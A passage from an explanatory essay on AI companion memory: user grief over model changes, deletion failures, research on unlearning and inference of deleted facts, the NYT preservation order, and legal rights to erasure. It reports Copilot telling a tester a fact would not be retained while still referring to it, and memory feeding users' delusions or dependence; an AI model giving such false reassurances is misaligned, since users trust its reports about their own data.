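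The replacement of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many users found warm, supports the same conclusion. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, then temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users because of a severe backlash. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning over a lost "friend of my heart". In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), another user says of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." OpenAI had changed the model but not the users' chat histories. Presumably, a new model could have used every old note about Rui's owner and still not have been the same companion.

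*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) proposes a theory that users recognise a robot or similar companion partly by its appearance and voice, its usual behaviour, and their shared history with it. The paper also cites a short experiment in which memory of earlier interactions was not enough by itself to make people feel they were dealing with the same agent.

The evidence about lost history itself is thin. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, searched four years of early Replika discussions for reports of faults and found 866 records, about 6 percent of the total, that matched phrases about lost progress. The average tone of these records was very slightly positive. However, a program scored the tone from the words alone, and a post that began "I love my Replika" would tend to score well whatever had gone wrong, so the average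 is weak evidence that users didn't much mind.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer the broadest comparison in *Disrupted Companionship*, which covers 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a company changed or ended a companion. In one, the app Chai experimented with limiting visible chat history to the last 14 days, and users objected because they reread and resumed old conversations. Others were complete shutdowns. Some users of the companion app Soulmate described its shutdown as a death.

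For 19 of these events, they compared seven million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before the change and the 14 days after it, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for other causes. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling all rose immediately. The response tended to be worse when the change cut off the ways users had kept up the relationship, and when the company gave them little help with the transition.

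These are changes in what people discussed on forums, so they can't show how many people became ill or suicidal. The choice of events also leans towards bad outcomes, because Do and colleagues included most changes only if there was already a record of users reacting badly. Still, the results give companies good reason to warn people and let them keep a copy of their history. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced feelings of loss, particularly among people who were more attached.

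### When remembering makes things worse

Families have also sued over companions and assistants that they say made users too attached. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. They blame features including its persistent memory, which they say accumulated intimate details about their son. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm content but did not end the conversations. These claims are not court findings, and OpenAI denied responsibility in its response that November.

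The allegations suggest different remedies. If memory helped make the boy dependent, the remedy might be an assistant that remembers less. If OpenAI's systems detected the danger and didn't act on it, the remedy would be closer to a safety summary. A company could do both by keeping a brief warning and storing much less of the intimate detail that makes a companion hard to leave.

Memory could plausibly deepen a delusion too. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him might get a sceptical answer from an assistant that had never heard of them. If every conversation starts with a stored note about the neighbours, the assistant may take the spying for granted. Jain and colleagues found that a short profile made several models more likely to take the user's side, which gives some reason to worry, though their tests involved students and everyday quarrels. A fuller memory could also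 help him if it included the evening last month when he himself doubted that the neighbours were spying.

Do and colleagues cite a long-running experiment in which people who used a chatbot more heavily were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But lonelier people may use chatbots more, and the finding doesn't isolate the effect of memory, which is only one of many things that could keep people coming back.

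Users' hurt when a companion forgets them or changes therefore isn't enough to show that it should remember more. Someone may miss a companion badly and still be better off relying on it less. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as a safety concern in itself, because a model built to be emotionally responsive had led its users to oppose its withdrawal.

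This doesn't mean companies should cut people off for their own good. After a 14-year-old user's suicide and the legal and regulatory pressure that followed, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November. Do and colleagues note that later research found some of these users were highly distressed to lose access. The company had encouraged teenagers to confide in its characters, so it owed them help in coping with that loss as well as protection from the chats.

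## Can an assistant that is asked to forget do so?

People sometimes want an assistant to forget something they confided in it. Suppose a man told ChatGPT in March that he had just been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. In September he starts a job where he often shares his screen, and he types, "Please forget my diagnosis." ChatGPT can delete a saved memory when a user asks, but by then the diagnosis may also be in several places that this deletion doesn't reach.

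### Where the diagnosis might be

He has to deal with each place separately. Going by OpenAI's current help page on memory, the steps would be roughly these:

| Where it might be | What he can do | What that may leave |
|---|---|---|
| A saved memory | Delete it in settings or ask ChatGPT to forget it | The chat it came from, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Current and archived chats | Delete every chat that mentions it | Any saved memory made from those chats |
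| The memory summary | Delete the item | The chats behind it |
| A clinic letter in his file library | Delete the file | Chats in which ChatGPT discussed the letter |
| Emails in a connected Gmail account | Disconnect Gmail | The emails, and past chats that used them |
| A model trained on his chats | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Whatever existing models have already learned |

OpenAI advises users to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from. Turning off the broader memory settings doesn't delete any chats, though turning off "Reference chat history" does schedule what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. OpenAI doesn't promise that an item deleted from the memory summary will stay out of it while the chats it came from remain, so users would do better to delete those chats first.

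Deleted chats disappear from a user's account at once. OpenAI normally erases them from its own systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

### Asking it to forget

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) tested in August 2026 whether ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot would forget a fact when asked. With ChatGPT, the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Copilot said it would not retain the fact, which was gone from its list of saved memories, but then referred to it because it was still in the chat history.

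These are single demonstrations, so they can't show how often assistants fail this way. The results are also expected given the help page, since the conversation containing the fact still existed. The reassurance is the worst part, because a user who believes it has no reason to look for the remaining copies.

Gemini users can delete a single message, whereas ChatGPT users have to delete the whole conversation, so Ohrimenko also tested this feature of Gemini. A user told Gemini that he lived in Paris, then asked whether he could swim nearby and which museums to visit. He deleted the messages that mentioned Paris by name. Later he asked for help with a job advertisement that required applicants to state their preferred city, and Gemini named Paris. Its earlier answers about the Seine and the Louvre were still in the chat.

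### Deleting what the model wrote

Gemini had written those clues itself, using the message that the user later deleted. Ohrimenko's proposal is to delete such answers along with the message. She calls a reply tainted by a message *m* if the model had *m* in its input when it wrote the reply, or had another tainted reply there. The full set to delete is

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*r*₁) ∪ Dep(*r*₂) ∪ …,

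where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the replies written with *m* in the input. Take a chat of eight messages in which the first is "I live in Paris" and the even-numbered ones are replies. If the model had the first message in its input for replies 2, 4 and 8 but not for 6, then deleting it means deleting 1, 2, 4 and 8.

If deleting a message meant deleting everything derived from it, deleting the first message of an ordinary chat would delete everything after it, because each reply draws on the ones before. The effect would also extend across chats. If a profile were written from two hundred chats, deleting any one of them would delete the profile and every reply the model wrote with the profile in its input.

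Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids this by giving the model much less to read. For each new question it retrieves at most five past messages that resemble the question, and it records which ones it used. When the user asks to delete something, it follows those records and removes every reply that depended on it. She tested it with 100 invented people, each of whom shared ten facts and then asked for one to be removed. This is how often the system could still answer a question about the removed fact:

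| System | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| No memory at all | 1% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary memory, with an instruction to remove facts on request | 96% | 98.5% |
| DeLLM | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The ordinary memory was a weak baseline because it relied only on an instruction to forget. In a second test, with longer facts about fictitious authors, GPT-5 nano with ordinary memory answered 95 percent of questions about the facts it had been asked to forget, up from 89 percent before the requests. Ohrimenko suspects that the requests repeated the facts and so put them back near the end of the model's input. On the same test, DeLLM scored 27.5 and 37.5 percent with the two models, close to the 32.5 and 35 percent they scored by guessing with no memory.

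In both tests, DeLLM answered questions about the facts the user wanted to keep at least as well after deletion as before. But even before any deletion, it is less accurate than a model that reads the entire conversation, because it gives the model so little to read. On questions about long conversations between pairs of people, DeLLM was right 79 percent of the time with GPT-4.1 nano and 69 percent with GPT-5 nano, compared with 84 and 76 percent when the model had the entire conversation. That loss seems acceptable, especially compared with the obvious alternative of deleting every message that resembles the unwanted fact. To forget as thoroughly as DeLLM, that method had to delete so much that accuracy on the other facts fell from 100 to about 26 percent.

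A message removed from everything the model can read may still exist in the stored files. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, examined what a thief would find there. Databases often leave deleted rows in place until something overwrites them, and backups keep everything. They also found that when mem0, a widely available memory program, deleted a memory, it copied the text into a history table.

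One proposed remedy is to encrypt each memory with a key calculated from the keys of everything in the model's input when it wrote that memory. To forget a message, the system destroys the message's own key. Every summary and note written from it then becomes unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. In tests on ten long conversations, an attacker with all the files and the current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had an independent key and the system destroyed only the deleted message's key, and none when the keys were linked. Most of the 67 came from text the model had written.

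This protection takes a lot of innocent material with it. If a user forgets a random share *p* of her messages, and a memory depends on *f* messages, the chance of losing that memory is about

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᶠ*.

If each message has a 1 percent chance of being forgotten (*p* = 0.01), a note written from four messages has about a 4 percent chance of being erased, and a summary that depends on 150 has about a 78 percent chance. The measured losses were close to this, at 3.8 percent of memories when the model wrote them from four messages at a time and 73 percent when it summarised whole sessions. The system can rewrite the lost summaries from the surviving messages, but it must run the model again for each affected session. The big background profiles that companies now favour are therefore about the worst design for forgetting one thing without losing others.

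### Guessing the diagnosis again

Suppose the man with bipolar disorder uses a system that does all this perfectly, deleting his March message, every reply that drew on it and every summary. Three of his other chats remain. In one he asked whether he could take ibuprofen with lamotrigine, a drug used to treat both epilepsy and bipolar disorder. In another he moved a meeting because of an appointment with his psychiatrist, and in the third he asked for a mood diary template.

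None of these states the diagnosis, but together they come close. Here are some made-up figures, which treat the psychiatrist and the diary as independent clues among people with the same condition:

| Condition | Share of people on lamotrigine | Chance of mentioning a psychiatrist | Chance of wanting a mood diary | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.216 |
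| Something else | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

By Bayes' rule, the chance that he has bipolar disorder is

0.216 / (0.0025 + 0.216 + 0.02) ≈ 0.91.

A language model wouldn't do this calculation, but it could make the same guess, as could anyone reading his history. A synthesised profile might even reintroduce the diagnosis as something new.

The methods for tracing copies don't help here, because the user wrote these messages himself and no model used the March message to produce them. Ohrimenko concedes that DeLLM would miss a user's own remark about running beside the Seine. The proof for the encryption scheme assumes that a user's messages are independent of each other, which is not true of a diagnosis and a prescription.

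He could delete the clues too, if he knew which ones mattered. Suppose he has mentioned lamotrigine in two chats, and either mention reveals his condition when combined with the clue about the psychiatrist or the one about the diary. That makes four revealing pairs. He can break all four by deleting both lamotrigine chats, or by deleting the clues about the psychiatrist and the diary. The second choice is probably better, since the assistant could still check his other medicines against lamotrigine. It wouldn't fully restore his privacy, because on the figures above the drug alone leaves a 40 percent chance of bipolar disorder.

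Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, built a large test on this idea. They wrote 456 secrets into fifteen fictional histories of work, family and social life, which averaged 2,893 messages each. Each secret had about eight clues, scattered over eight sessions. About sixteen minimal combinations of these clues were enough to reveal the secret, but no single clue was. If the clues to delete were chosen perfectly, deleting three on average, and never more than five, would break every combination.

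The tests covered five memory designs and four models. Deleting only the message that stated the secret, and anything derived from it, left 85 to 99 percent of secrets recoverable from the surviving clues. When a model chose ten more messages to delete from the twenty that best matched the user's request, 39 to 76 percent of secrets were still recoverable.

Ten deletions should have been enough, so the problem was finding the right messages. The software searched for messages that resembled the request, but many clues don't resemble it. For example, "Can you move Thursday's meeting?" has little in common with "Forget my diagnosis." The twenty candidates contained only about half of the clues. Deleting all twenty helped little more than deleting the best ten, but choosing ten from a pool of sixty lowered recovery by another 12 to 24 percentage points.

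The assistants also seemed to have forgotten more than they had. In the simplest design, after the extra deletions, the assistant answered about one question in ten correctly when it had to search its own memory. When it was given the surviving clues directly, the same model answered more than four in ten correctly. If the man tests the deletion by asking the assistant what illness he has and it can't answer, it may only have failed to find clues that are still stored.

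These percentages don't measure the risk to an ordinary user, because Zhang and colleagues designed the clues to be sufficient, and nobody knows how often real conversations contain such complete trails. The model also received the relevant messages already picked out and chose among four answers, though it could decline and had to be right with the options in either order. Someone reading through a stolen history would have a harder time. Rates were much lower in another test, *MemLeak* (2026), where deleted facts could be rebuilt from related text in 18.3 percent of cases and from retained images in 12 percent.

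Ohrimenko suggests showing the user everything the system plans to delete and asking for confirmation. For inferred facts, the system could list the chats that point to the diagnosis and let the user choose which to delete. The user would want to open this list somewhere private. The system would also have to infer the diagnosis to make the list, which is odd but probably unavoidable.

### If a model has trained on the chat

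If the man left model training switched on, OpenAI may have used his March chat to improve a later model. Somebody can find and delete the entry for his diagnosis in a store of memories, but there is no such entry in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Training on a chat changes many of them very slightly, and the same numbers help produce everything else the model writes. Engineers can't simply subtract the change afterwards, because each later step of training started from weights the chat had already altered.

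The sure way to remove a chat's influence is to retrain the model, or the affected part of it, without that chat. A company is unlikely to do this for one person's request. Approximate unlearning methods require less computation. They estimate how the chat influenced the model's weights and adjust the weights to cancel that influence. Ohrimenko notes that someone may still be able to extract the data from the adjusted model. She cites a 2025 paper by Hayes and colleagues whose title refers to the risk of "a false sense of privacy".

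Inference is also a problem inside the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that the consequences of a fact can persist in the weights after the fact itself is edited. Some research in 2026 tries to suppress a fact in the weights and the external memory together. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) describe one such method in *AfterDeleteBench*, but caution that the work is very recent and had not yet appeared in peer-reviewed proceedings.

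One test that left the models' weights unchanged shows why external memory deserves attention first. Researchers gave small models invented secrets, then deleted the original messages but left a summary that repeated the secrets. One direct question recovered about two-thirds of the secrets from the main model, and none from matched versions that had never received them.

A model may well have retained nothing recoverable from one chat among billions, but the user has no way to check. OpenAI's help page explains how to stop future training and doesn't cover what happens to models already trained. Turning off the training setting before confiding in the assistant is much safer than asking for deletion afterwards.

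### When a court stopped the deletions

For more than four months in 2025, OpenAI kept chats that many ChatGPT users had deleted, despite its promise to erase them. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted its logs of ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused their request that OpenAI preserve all the logs, but asked whether it could separate out the chats that users had asked it to delete, or anonymise them.

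By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether, without a court order, it would preserve data that was due to be deleted, and the plaintiffs had presented figures suggesting that users were deleting a significant number of conversations. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Judge Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

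The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or developers whose contracts meant that OpenAI had no stored data to preserve.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and Wang declined within days. In its 3 June objection in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI complained to the district judge, Sidney Stein, that the order disregarded the privacy decisions of hundreds of millions of users. Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he reasoned that it was a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may be true of some users, but the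 order is hard on the man with the diagnosis, whose reason for deleting his chats was unrelated to copyright.

The two sides then agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended that duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the news organisations had listed, wherever those users were.

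The effect of pressing "delete" in June 2025 depended partly on where the user lived, because the continuing duty that kept a Chicago user's deleted chat in the separate store didn't cover a user in Manchester. In October, OpenAI said it still held data from April to September. The period probably starts in April because chats deleted in the month before the order had not yet been erased. Only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which the company has updated since, doesn't say whether it has deleted the data.

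The lawsuit also gave outsiders access to some users' chats. After losing a separate dispute, OpenAI made 20 million conversations available to the plaintiffs, under tight controls and after a process meant to remove or mask personal details. The argument over deletion continued into 2026. In July, Moreno reported in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* (2026) that the news organisations had asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs. In August, the company denied violating a preservation order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

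## Is a user entitled to be forgotten?

Whether a user is entitled to be forgotten does not depend only on whether the company can delete everything or whether a court allows it to try. Suppose a married man spends eight months telling a companion app about an affair with a colleague. He ends the affair, stays with his wife, and writes to the companion, "I want you to forget about her." He could be asking for any of four things, and he may be entitled to only some of them.

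### Four things he could mean

As before, let *M* be the stored notes about a user, *q* his latest question and *f* the model that answers. Let *m* be whatever *M* contains about the affair, and *M* ∖ *m* the rest. The claims are then:

- Silence: no answer states *m* or plainly refers to it.
- No influence: every answer is as likely as it would be without *m*, so that *f*(· | [*M* ∥ *q*]) = *f*(· | [*M* ∖ *m* ∥ *q*]).
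- Erasure: no store holds *m* or anything made from it.
- A fresh start: the companion answers him as it would answer a stranger, so that *f*(· | [*M* ∥ *q*]) = *f*(· | *q*).

A company can stop a companion from mentioning something a user wants forgotten and still let that information influence its answers. Suppose a man has asked his companion to forget his affair with a colleague. He later asks whether to go to a conference in Lisbon, and the companion tells him to stay at home because conferences are tiring. It gives this advice because it remembers that the colleague will be there, though it doesn't mention her.

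The company could prevent that by withholding every note about the affair from the model. He would then get the same advice as any married man with his job. But the transcripts would still be on the company's servers, where his wife's lawyer or a thief might obtain them.

Suppose a user has the company delete every message about an affair, and every note made from those messages. The company still has two years of his other chats, so the companion goes on using his nickname and teasing him about his boss. If he wants it to forget him entirely, he has to ask for much more to be deleted.

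But granting a later claim on the list doesn't always secure an earlier one. An unpersonalised temporary chat gives him something close to a fresh start for one conversation, while the company keeps everything. Erasure doesn't guarantee silence either, because the companion might work out the affair again from a hotel booking he once asked about, and mention it.

### Taking back consent

The simplest argument for an entitlement treats his request as a withdrawal of permission:

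1. The company may keep what he confided only because he agreed to it.
2. Someone who lets another party hold private information can end that permission at any time.
3. By asking to be forgotten, he ends it.
4. So the company must stop holding the information.

If this works, it establishes a right to erasure, since a company that has merely gone quiet is still holding the information.

The second premise seems false when applied to friends, but it is more plausible for records. If the man had told his brother about the affair, he could hardly withdraw his consent to his brother's remembering it. The brother couldn't forget on request, and the memory would also be part of his own life, because he would have lain awake over it and perhaps lied to his sister-in-law. But a company can delete a file, and this file is part of the life stories of only the man and the people he wrote about. Deleting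 it is more like returning a former lover's letters when asked, which many people would feel obliged to do.

The first premise causes more difficulty. A company may have other reasons for keeping a chat, such as a legal duty, and withdrawing consent doesn't remove those. But the user may never have seriously agreed, and that tends to strengthen his claim. ChatGPT, for instance, creates most of its saved memories without an explicit request. If he never agreed to a note, he doesn't need to withdraw anything, and the company has to explain why it has the note at all.

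Withdrawing consent can't undo the advice a user has already received, and it doesn't entitle him to a fresh start. A company that has banned someone for threatening its staff doesn't have to take him back as a new customer just because he no longer consents to its keeping his chats.

### Room to change

Another argument starts from what he is trying to do with his life:

1. People have a strong interest in being able to change, and in having others treat them as they are now.
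2. An assistant that goes on treating someone in the light of old disclosures works against that interest.
3. A company that invites people to confide in its product shouldn't make change harder for them if it can easily avoid doing so.
4. So when a user asks, the company should stop old disclosures from shaping how the product treats him.

This is a reason for the companion not to mention what he said or let it influence how it treats him. An objector can fairly say that it isn't a reason to erase the transcripts, because the company could leave them untouched in an archive while the companion treated him as a contented husband.

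The best reply is that he has only the company's word that the affair no longer affects the advice about Lisbon, whereas an erased record can't affect anything. He may also find it harder to put the affair behind him while he knows a full account exists. This second reason doesn't depend on distrust, but its strength varies a good deal from person to person. The first would be weaker if outsiders could verify that a company keeps its archive separate from its model.

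Another objection is that remembering often helps people change. A user who had an affair with a colleague may be staying away from her because he remembers how badly it went, and a companion that has forgotten the affair might encourage him to meet her for a drink. Defenders of the entitlement can answer that it leaves the choice with him. That answer is harder to accept if he wants the companion to forget because he is about to resume the affair and is tired of its warnings. Still, an adult may stop seeing a friend whose advice he dislikes, and it is hard to see why he should have less freedom with software.

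The interest in changing is also the best argument for a fresh start. For two years the companion has been the confidant of an unhappy husband. Even with the affair deleted from its memory, it may treat his marriage as a problem to solve, because so many of his other remarks were complaints. He could open a new account, but he would lose everything else he had told it, including months of conversation about his late father. Users can already get something close to a fresh start by leaving, so the dispute is mostly about how much they should have to give up for it.

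### A listener that keeps everything

The imbalance between a user who forgets and a company that doesn't provides a third argument:

1. The user forgets most of what he confided, while the company keeps nearly all of it.
2. Whoever has a full record of another person's confidences has power over that person, who can't foresee or contest how they will use it.
3. People should be able to end such power over them unless there is a good reason for it to continue.
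4. So, without such a reason, he may require erasure.

The first premise is well supported for speech, since people recall very little of a conversation a month later. Typed chats reduce the gap only if the user rereads them.

Confiding between friends is usually mutual, which gives each a reason to be careful with the other's secrets. The user's brother, who knows about the affair, has probably told him a few things too. A company doesn't confide in him, so he lacks this protection with it.

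One could try to correct the imbalance by giving him a copy of everything. This would help him dispute a false account of what he said, but it wouldn't prevent a leak, and it would put a second copy on a laptop that his wife also uses.

A harder objection is that doctors and banks also keep records of things people have forgotten, and patients can't usually have their notes destroyed on request. But a doctor has a professional duty of confidentiality, and may need an old record to treat the patient safely or answer a complaint. A company that accepted comparable duties would have a stronger case for keeping a user's chats. It would still need a reason to keep them, and if the reason is that the user might want to talk about the subject again, he can reject it.

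The user has to remember a particular item to ask for its erasure. If he confided 500 things and remembered only 4 percent of them, he could name 20. He could delete his whole history instead, but that would also erase the conversations about his father. An argument based on his forgetting therefore supports expiry dates or regular reviews at least as well as it supports a right that he has to invoke item by item.

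### What counts against erasure

The chats are also about his wife and the colleague, neither of whom agreed to appear in them. This is usually another reason to erase the chats, since most people would presumably rather a company didn't have notes about them.

Sometimes another person would want the record kept. Suppose the chats show that the colleague tried to end the affair and he threatened to tell her manager. They might help her prove what he did, though she doesn't know they exist. But a general duty to preserve private admissions in case a victim came forward would also stop people from burning their diaries. It seems better to make an exception only for serious and continuing danger, not for infidelity alone. Where there is such danger, the earlier argument for a brief safety note that the user can't refuse applies.

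Whether someone may delete records that bear on a legal dispute depends largely on when he does it. A man who throws out old letters while tidying his desk has done nothing wrong, but if he shreds them after his wife's lawyer has written to him, he may be destroying evidence. The same is true of chats. But even a user who deletes his chats before any dispute of his own may have them kept because of someone else's, as happened when the news organisations' lawsuit stopped OpenAI from erasing ChatGPT users' chats.

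He may also need the deleted messages himself, since they would be his best evidence if he later claims that the companion manipulated him into spending thousands on subscriptions. Fast and thorough deletion would benefit a company facing such claims, which is a reason to let users take a copy first.

He may also regret the erasure. Suppose he asks for it at three in the morning, an hour after confessing to his wife. A week later she asks whether he ever planned to leave her. He wants to answer truthfully but doesn't trust his memory, and he can no longer read what he wrote at the time.

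The four claims suggest a way to deal with this. The company can grant silence and no influence at once, because it can reverse both, and wait a few days before erasing anything. Waiting is worthwhile if

*rL* > *dhE*,

where *r* is the chance that he would regret an immediate erasure, *L* is what he would then have lost, *d* is the number of days' delay, *h* is the chance on each day that someone finds the record, and *E* is the harm if they do. Suppose *r* is 0.1, *L* is 50, *E* is 1,000 and the delay is a week. The left side is 5. If *h* is one in 10,000, the right side is 0.7 and he should wait. If someone he fears is searching his phone, and could restore the hidden chats from it, *h* might be 5 percent a day. The right side is then 350, and he needs the chats gone immediately. So a delay is defensible only if he can skip it.

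OpenAI's 30-day allowance for erasing deleted chats has the cost of a delay without this benefit, because the user loses access at once.

These objections carry little weight against a request for silence. Other people, courts and the user's own future self lose little if the companion stops bringing up the colleague, and the exception for emergencies is narrow. A request that the memory not influence the companion is almost as easy to defend. The user also has a strong claim to erasure, but it should give way to a live legal dispute or a serious danger, and it is reasonable to make him confirm the request after a few days. His entitlement to a fresh start seems to go no further than the freedom to leave without losing more than necessary.

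### Article 17 of the GDPR

European law is strongest on erasure. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose formal name is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), contains a "right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')" in Article 17. A person can require whoever controls data about him to erase it without undue delay if one of six grounds applies. For the man's chats, they would work out roughly like this:

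| Ground | Would it help him? |
|---|---|
| The data are no longer necessary for the purpose for which the company collected them | Arguable, since the company may reply that personalisation lasts as long as his account |
| He withdraws the consent on which the processing rests, and there is no other legal basis | Yes, if the company relied on consent and not on something else, such as its contract with him |
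| He objects, and the company has no overriding legitimate grounds | Possibly, if the company relied on its own legitimate interests |
| The company processed the data unlawfully | Only if he can show it |
| A law requires the company to erase the data | Probably not |
| The company collected the data in offering an online service directly to a child | No, though it could help someone who confided in an app at 15 |

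Consent may matter more for an affair than for most subjects. The GDPR gives extra protection to several kinds of information, including health, religion and a person's sex life, and explicit consent is one of the main grounds for processing them. If the company relied on that consent for the chats about the affair, he can withdraw it without giving a reason or showing that the information is old, false or harmful.

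Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists the exceptions to this right in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. They cover processing that is necessary for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archiving and research in the public interest, and for establishing, exercising or defending legal claims. In a private chat, the exceptions for legal claims and legal obligations are likely to matter most. Article 17 has no cooling-off period for someone who asks for erasure in distress.

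Article 17 gives the right to erasure to the person the data are about, no matter who typed them, so the colleague could also ask the company to erase what he wrote about her, though she would first have to find out that it exists. Article 17 has no specific rule for a sentence about both of them, such as "She told me she loves me", that he wants to keep and she wants erased.

A user's brother can remember whatever the user tells him and even write it in a diary, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. European lawmakers gave people rights against organisations and left confidences between friends to custom. AI companions are hard to fit into this division because a user may talk to one as he would to his brother, while a company holds the record.

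Article 17 of the GDPR also doesn't suit a user who wants to keep his chats but not be reminded of them. Erasure would stop the reminders by destroying the chats. Article 18 lets him have a company store data without otherwise using them, but only in certain situations, such as while the two sides dispute whether the data are accurate. Article 21 lets him object to a particular use, depending on the company's legal basis for it. He has no general right to have a company keep his memories and be discreet about them. Article 17 gives him a fresh start only as a side effect of erasing everything.

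### Why Google Spain is an imperfect precedent

The best-known case on the right to be forgotten is older than the GDPR. According to the Human Rights Guide's *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* published two notices in 1998 about the forced sale of property to recover social security debts. The notices, one of which concerned Mario Costeja González, later went online. In 2009 he asked the paper to remove them, arguing that the matter had been resolved years before, and the paper refused because the law had justified publication. He then asked Google to remove the links.

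In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine's operator is responsible for how it processes personal data on other people's pages. People can therefore ask the operator to remove a link from the results of a search on their name, even if the page is lawful and stays online. They don't have to prove that the link harms them. The court held that a person's rights generally outweigh the operator's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page through that person's name, though particular reasons, such as the person's role in public life, can change the balance.

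The notice about Costeja González wasn't erased. It stayed in the newspaper's archive, and somebody searching for 1998 property auctions might still have found it. An assistant would do the equivalent if it kept an item but stopped recalling it for one kind of question. That remedy was sensible when the newspaper had the archive and Google had the index. A companion company has both, along with any profile it has written from them, so if it removed an item only from the index, it would still have the item and anything the profile had drawn from it.

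The harm was different too. Costeja González feared what strangers would think when they looked him up. The man with the affair may be the only person who ever reads his chats, and he may be bothered by how the companion behaves towards him. A right to control what others find under his name would not change that behaviour.

The court was concerned with information that had become inadequate, irrelevant or excessive for the search engine's purposes, partly because years had passed. But an affair that ended last month is still highly relevant to advice about his marriage. If he had to show that it was out of date, he would lose, although he may have better reasons for wanting it forgotten now than he will in ten years. Withdrawal of consent is a better ground for him because it doesn't depend on how old the information is.

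A user's claim to have private chats forgotten is easier to justify than a claim against a search engine in two respects. The public has no claim to find the chats, so the interest that most limits the right against search engines is usually missing. And one of the court's main worries was that searching a name gathers scattered facts into a profile that would otherwise have been very hard to assemble. A synthesised memory does this more thoroughly, using facts the user never published.

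A legal right to erasure may also help users less than it appears to. A legal clinic at Sciences Po in Paris tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI for BEUC, the European consumer organisation. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) concluded that the GDPR and other EU laws were promising but had limited practical effect on manipulative designs that make users dependent. A user who has become dependent may not want to use a right to erasure.

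### What the companion laws grant

Since 2025, New York, California and China have made rules specifically for companion chatbots. New York has two sets. Article 47 of its General Business Law has applied to companions since November 2025, and Article 48, which protects minors, takes effect on 1 January 2027. They differ greatly in what they offer someone who asks to be forgotten:

| Law | Silence | No influence | Erasure | Fresh start |
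|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York, Article 47 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| China, Interim Measures | Only through deletion | Only through deletion | Yes, for past interactions such as chat history | Not covered |
| New York, Article 48 | Yes, for minors' health and personal matters | Yes, for the same matters | Not covered | Nearly, in each new session |

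The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, makes memory part of the definition of a companion chatbot, but operators don't violate it by refusing to forget a user. It defines a companion chatbot as a system with humanlike responses that can meet a user's social needs, including by being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a protocol for suicidal content and remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

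SB 243 leaves duties under other laws in place. California's general privacy law lets consumers ask many businesses to delete personal information collected from them, with exceptions. The man could make such a request if he lived in Los Angeles, but it is less clear that it would cover a conclusion the company had drawn itself, such as "The user is unhappy in his marriage".

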